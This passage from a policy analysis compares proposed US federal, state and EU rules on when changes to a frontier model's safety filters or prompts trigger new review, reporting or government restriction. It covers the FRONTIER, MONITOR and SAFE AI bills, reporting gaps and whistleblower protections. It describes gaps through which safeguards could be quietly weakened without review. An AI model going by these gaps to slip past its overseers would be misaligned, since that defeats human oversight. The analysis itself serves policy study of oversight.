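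The relaxed filter could meet both definitions. It changes how the company mitigates risk, and letting through five times as many attackers' requests looks like a significant change. It also changes how the model is deployed. The bill's examples of a substantial modification are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. Like a looser filter, each of these lets users do more with the model.

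But the second definition is partly circular. A change counts only if it makes a new risk assessment necessary, and the company has to decide that before doing the assessment. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write criteria for both triggers. Those criteria would largely determine whether the law covered changes to filters and prompts.

The bill is also unclear about retraining. Its definition of a frontier model treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as kinds of substantial modification, but its definition of substantial modification covers only changes in deployment. In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o and offered it under the same name with the same features. An update like that doesn't change how the model is deployed, so the developer would have to report it only if the retrained version counted as a new model, a term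 the bill doesn't define.

The duty to publish a report falls on the model's developer, which also leaves a gap for companies that host a model someone else developed. If Microsoft's Azure service loosened the filter it adds to OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have changed nothing and Microsoft would not be the developer. States could fill this gap, since the July bill would have let them keep regulating deployers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

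The bill does better on secrecy. A company could remove details of its safeguards from a published report if it explained why and sent the Under Secretary the full version. It could therefore disclose the filter's threshold to the regulator while keeping it from attackers.

For a very large developer, the verification organisation could also examine the filter without waiting for either trigger. It would assess the company's safeguards continuously, have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. It could notice a series of changes, none significant alone, that together made the filter much weaker. A developer that had spent $3 billion over three years would face only the annual audit.

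Finally, the bill would replace the kind of power used against Fable. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and in court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way.

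Under these rules, Anthropic could have made the government defend the Fable order. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things would have helped, but might not have been enough. The bill excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from something other than a foundation model, but that broad category includes every chatbot in Anthropic's comparison.

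On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised version doesn't override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The July definitions of the two modifications may therefore change before Congress votes.

### Licences, government testing and a duty of care

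Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is one of two other proposals that would give the government more control before release. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for the assessments. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

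The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public could use them or the companies' own staff could use them for work. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. The draft would also let CAISI require a company to limit how quickly its models' abilities grow, so it would regulate the pace of development as well as the resulting models. Hashim considers it the strongest of the three bills, but points out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

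Approval before release doesn't by itself deal with a filter that changes afterwards. If a licence covers only the weights, the company can raise the filter's threshold the day after approval. If it covers the whole deployed configuration, every correction to a prompt could need a new licence. A workable licence would have to specify which safeguards the company must keep and how well they must perform, much as a change control plan does for a medical device. Evaluators inside the company could at least hear about the change, but they would still need the authority to demand a new test.

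| Regime | What is reviewed | Who reviews it | What triggers another review | Would the relaxed filter count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | The developer; the attorney general enforces | A new or substantially modified model | If the developer's own criteria include it |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | The developer; a new state office oversees it | Much the same | Much the same |
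| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Each year | An auditor might find it afterwards |
| EU code of practice | The argument that a model's risks are acceptable | The developer, then the AI Office | A change that materially undermines the argument | Yes, if the argument relied on the filter |
| US federal practice, 2026 | Models and safeguards | CAISI and other agencies | A major new model or a serious bypass | Unclear |
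| FRONTIER Act, July text | Framework, safeguards and model reports | Auditors and licensed verifiers | A significant change in mitigation or deployment | Probably, depending on later regulations |
| MONITOR Act | A model before release | A Commerce Department regulator, using verifiers | A new release | If the approval covers safeguards |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A model before internal or public use | Government evaluators | A new deployment | If a weaker safeguard counts as a new deployment |

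Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would give the government less power than any of these three bills. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Forty extra answers a day would be unlikely to meet that test unless one of them had already helped with a major attack. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A court hearing would give a company the due process that was missing in the Fable case, but an attacker could act before the court ruled. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws.

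Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators had considered a different approach, which combines a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care needs no definition of modification. A court would ask whether the company took reasonable care when it raised the threshold, for example by testing the new setting and watching for misuse. But the court would normally ask this only after someone had been hurt, and liability has weaknesses when harms are very large.

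### Deciding that a change is significant

The duties in these texts depend mostly on whether a change is "significant", "material" or "substantial", and the texts set no numerical threshold for any of these terms. As with New York City's hiring law, outsiders couldn't tell a developer that judged its change too small to report from one that had changed nothing.

One argument for a vague statute is that a list of every change needing review would soon be out of date, and companies would make their changes just outside it. Regulators can revise criteria more quickly than Congress can amend a law. They could also set numerical thresholds, as bank supervisors do. In the filter example, a rule might require a new assessment if the share of attackers' requests getting through rose more than one percentage point above the originally approved level, so the rise from 1% to 5% would qualify.

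Even with good criteria, officials would depend on the company to tell them about most changes, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act is weak on this point. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The bill's definition of such an incident includes any unauthorised modification of a model's weights but doesn't mention unauthorised changes to prompts or filters. If an employee secretly switched off the cyber filter, the company would have to report it only if the change led to serious harm, loss of control or another listed event. The unauthorised edit behind Grok's "white genocide" replies would probably not have been reportable.

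Employees are often the only people who know about such a change. The online critique *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill dropped the June draft's strong, industry-wide protections for whistleblowers. An engineer who saw her company weaken a filter and fail to report it could still tell the Under Secretary in confidence, but the bill itself wouldn't protect her from being fired for doing so.
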